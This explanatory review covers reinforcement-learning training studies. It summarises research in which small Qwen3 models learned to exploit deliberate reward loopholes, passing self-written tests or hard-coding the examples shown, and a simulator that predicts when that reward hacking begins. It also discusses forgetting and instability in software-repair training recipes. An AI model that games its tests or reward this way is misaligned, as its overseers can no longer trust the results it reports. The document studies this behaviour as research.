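Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a deliberate loophole to study when models start exploiting it. In one version, the model could earn the full reward by passing a test function it wrote itself. In the other, it could earn the full reward with code that handled only the examples shown in the question. The 325 runs covered 33 training recipes and more than 19 million answers.

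Exploits that were more common before training did not necessarily have an earlier onset. Part of the reason may be that training acts on the log-odds of a behaviour (the logarithm of its odds). Going from a 1% share to 50% raises the log-odds by 4.6, and going from 0.1% to 50% raises them by 6.9. If each update raised the log-odds by the same amount, the exploit that started at 0.1% would need only about 50% more steps, though it was ten times rarer. Differences in how strongly each training recipe reinforces the exploit can easily outweigh that.

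SimHack predicts the onset without running the full training. It begins with the measured shares of correct, exploiting and other answers to each question. In every simulated step, it draws answers from those shares, scores them much as GRPO would, and adjusts the log-odds. Leaving out a smoothing term, the adjustment is

$$
\Delta_{t+1}-\Delta_t=\eta_t\,\big(b_t+A_t\odot\Delta_t\big)
$$

$\Delta_t$ is the change in log-odds since the start of training, $\eta_t$ depends on the learning rate, and $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. The simulator learns from real runs how $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the answers just drawn. Through $b_t$, an exploit on one question can also make exploits on other questions more likely.

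The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset under eight recipes for the larger model. For comparison, they also predicted each recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe.

| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 0.67 |

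Both errors include a recipe with a low learning rate, for which both methods have an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached 50%. In that case, the paper uses the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method.

The saving in compute is harder to judge. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model. But measuring the starting shares required about a million answers from the larger model, roughly as many as it generates in 20 training runs at the default settings. Sampling takes less compute than training, and one measurement can be used for many recipes, but the paper doesn't report how much compute the measurement took.

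Deng and colleagues also found that the onset came at an earlier step when they sampled more answers per question. However, a step with 64 answers per question contains four times as many answers as a step with 16, so the onset came after fewer total answers only if it took less than a quarter as many steps.

The order of the questions had a large effect on the onset. Putting easy questions first led to an earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because correct answers became rarer later in training and competed less with exploits. The team used the simulator to choose four orders, which delayed the onset in real training by 96.6% on average relative to four comparison orders. The gain over a random order may be smaller, because the comparison orders included the easy-first order and one that put exploit-prone questions first.

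These dates should not be applied to the open mathematics runs, because the loopholes were deliberate, answers were at most 1,536 tokens long, and the team trained only a small set of added weights. The caution about repeated runs still applies. The median onset of five runs differed from that of five other runs of the same recipe by 23.5% on average. If onsets roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviation between single runs is about 40% of the typical onset. An exploit that typically appears at step 100 would then appear before step 60 or after step 140 in about a third of runs.

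### Recipes that failed after a good start

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested training recipes by checking whether a model could learn a small set of tasks and keep what it had learned. They chose 160 software repair tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts. Each update used 32 tasks with five attempts each, so an epoch took five updates.

Two public recipes, SkyRL and Prime-RL, climbed to a reward of about 70% and then became unstable. SkyRL finishes sampling before each update, while Prime-RL continues sampling during updates, so it trains partly on answers from older versions of the model. Prime-RL collapsed by epoch 11. Its settings came from an example for a 30-billion-parameter model, and using them on a smaller model may have caused some of the instability.

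The Arctic-SWE team then repaired the recipe in stages:

| Recipe | Result |
|---|---|
| Prime-RL | about 70%, then collapse by epoch 11 |
| No reward for invalid or unfinished attempts | 74.5%, then collapse from epoch 42 |
| Also checks the raw output for format errors | holds around 80%, with a peak of 87.3% |
| Also keeps the sampling and training programs consistent | 93.0% over epochs 100 to 150, 95.8% over epochs 200 to 230 |

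The second recipe would have looked stable in a 40-epoch test. Checking the raw output was necessary because the program that read the model's commands silently corrected malformed ones. Attempts with these errors could still earn a reward, so training reinforced the errors along with the rest of the attempt.

Liu and colleagues argue that such forgetting also matters in ordinary training, where a model sees each task less often. Suppose it learns a share $g$ of the unmastered tasks per epoch and forgets a share $d$ of the mastered ones. The mastered share $m$ stops growing when gains equal losses:

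$$
g(1-m)=d\,m\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=\frac{g}{g+d}
$$

With $g=10\%$ and $d=2\%$, mastery levels off at 83%, however long training continues. This explains a plateau below full mastery but not a collapse, which requires the rate of forgetting to rise.

The team later also found forgetting in a full-scale run. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, at step 250, then lost 8.6 points over the next 200 steps. Its score fell by 13.4% in relative terms, but the reported training reward fell by only 3.4%. The recipe permanently removed mastered tasks from training, and the reported reward was calculated as if the model could still solve them.

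To check that assumption, the researchers retested the model on tasks it had mastered by step 350. Its average reward on them fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks with the same settings stayed at about 0.97 on the tasks it had mastered. The team suggests that the smaller model lacks the capacity to retain old tasks while learning hard new ones.

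Forgetting could also go unnoticed in Skywork's models, because at the start of each stage the team removed questions that the model had always answered correctly in the previous stage. DAPO's dynamic sampling is safer because it discards a question's group of responses only from the current batch. If the model forgets how to solve the question, a later batch can include it again.

### How reliable the dates are

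Most onsets in the large table were each observed in a single run. *DAPO* warns that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences during training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their Arctic-SWE comparisons used one random seed. If a problem appears at step 300 in one project and step 450 in another, the difference could therefore be chance. The difference between 800 and 2,700 steps in Ring-Zero is harder to attribute to chance.

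Many tests also used smaller models than the ones whose training they were meant to guide. Tang and colleagues lacked the compute to compare training methods on their trillion-parameter model, which uses 63 billion parameters per token, so they ran all of these comparisons on their 104-billion-parameter model, which uses 7.4 billion. It is unclear whether this makes the reported dates too early or too late, because it was the larger model that failed in Skywork's data test and the smaller one that failed in Arctic-SWE.

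The published failures are also only some of those that occurred. Teams have more reason to describe a problem they solved than one that ended a run without explanation. This may be why so few rows in the table show a problem returning. The frequency of each problem across all attempts is unknown because none of these projects lists every run it started.

Decisions about when to stop can hide late problems. NVIDIA reset its training when validation scores fell or stopped improving, so in most cases, with the extended version of Run 1 as an exception, nobody knows whether the original run would have recovered. The Skywork team released its 32-billion-parameter model from step 1,000, although the listed training schedule continues to step 1,130. Releasing a good checkpoint is sensible, but its scores don't measure what happened in later steps. The Arctic-SWE team chose checkpoints using the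 same SWE-bench Verified problems on which it reports results, which may slightly inflate its peak scores.

A problem that did not appear during a run could still have appeared if training had continued. The 4,380 steps of *JustRL* and the 7,400 of ScaleRL are therefore stronger evidence of stability than a successful test of a few hundred steps. But each run covers only one model and one set of data, and changing either could cause a problem that did not appear in the original run.
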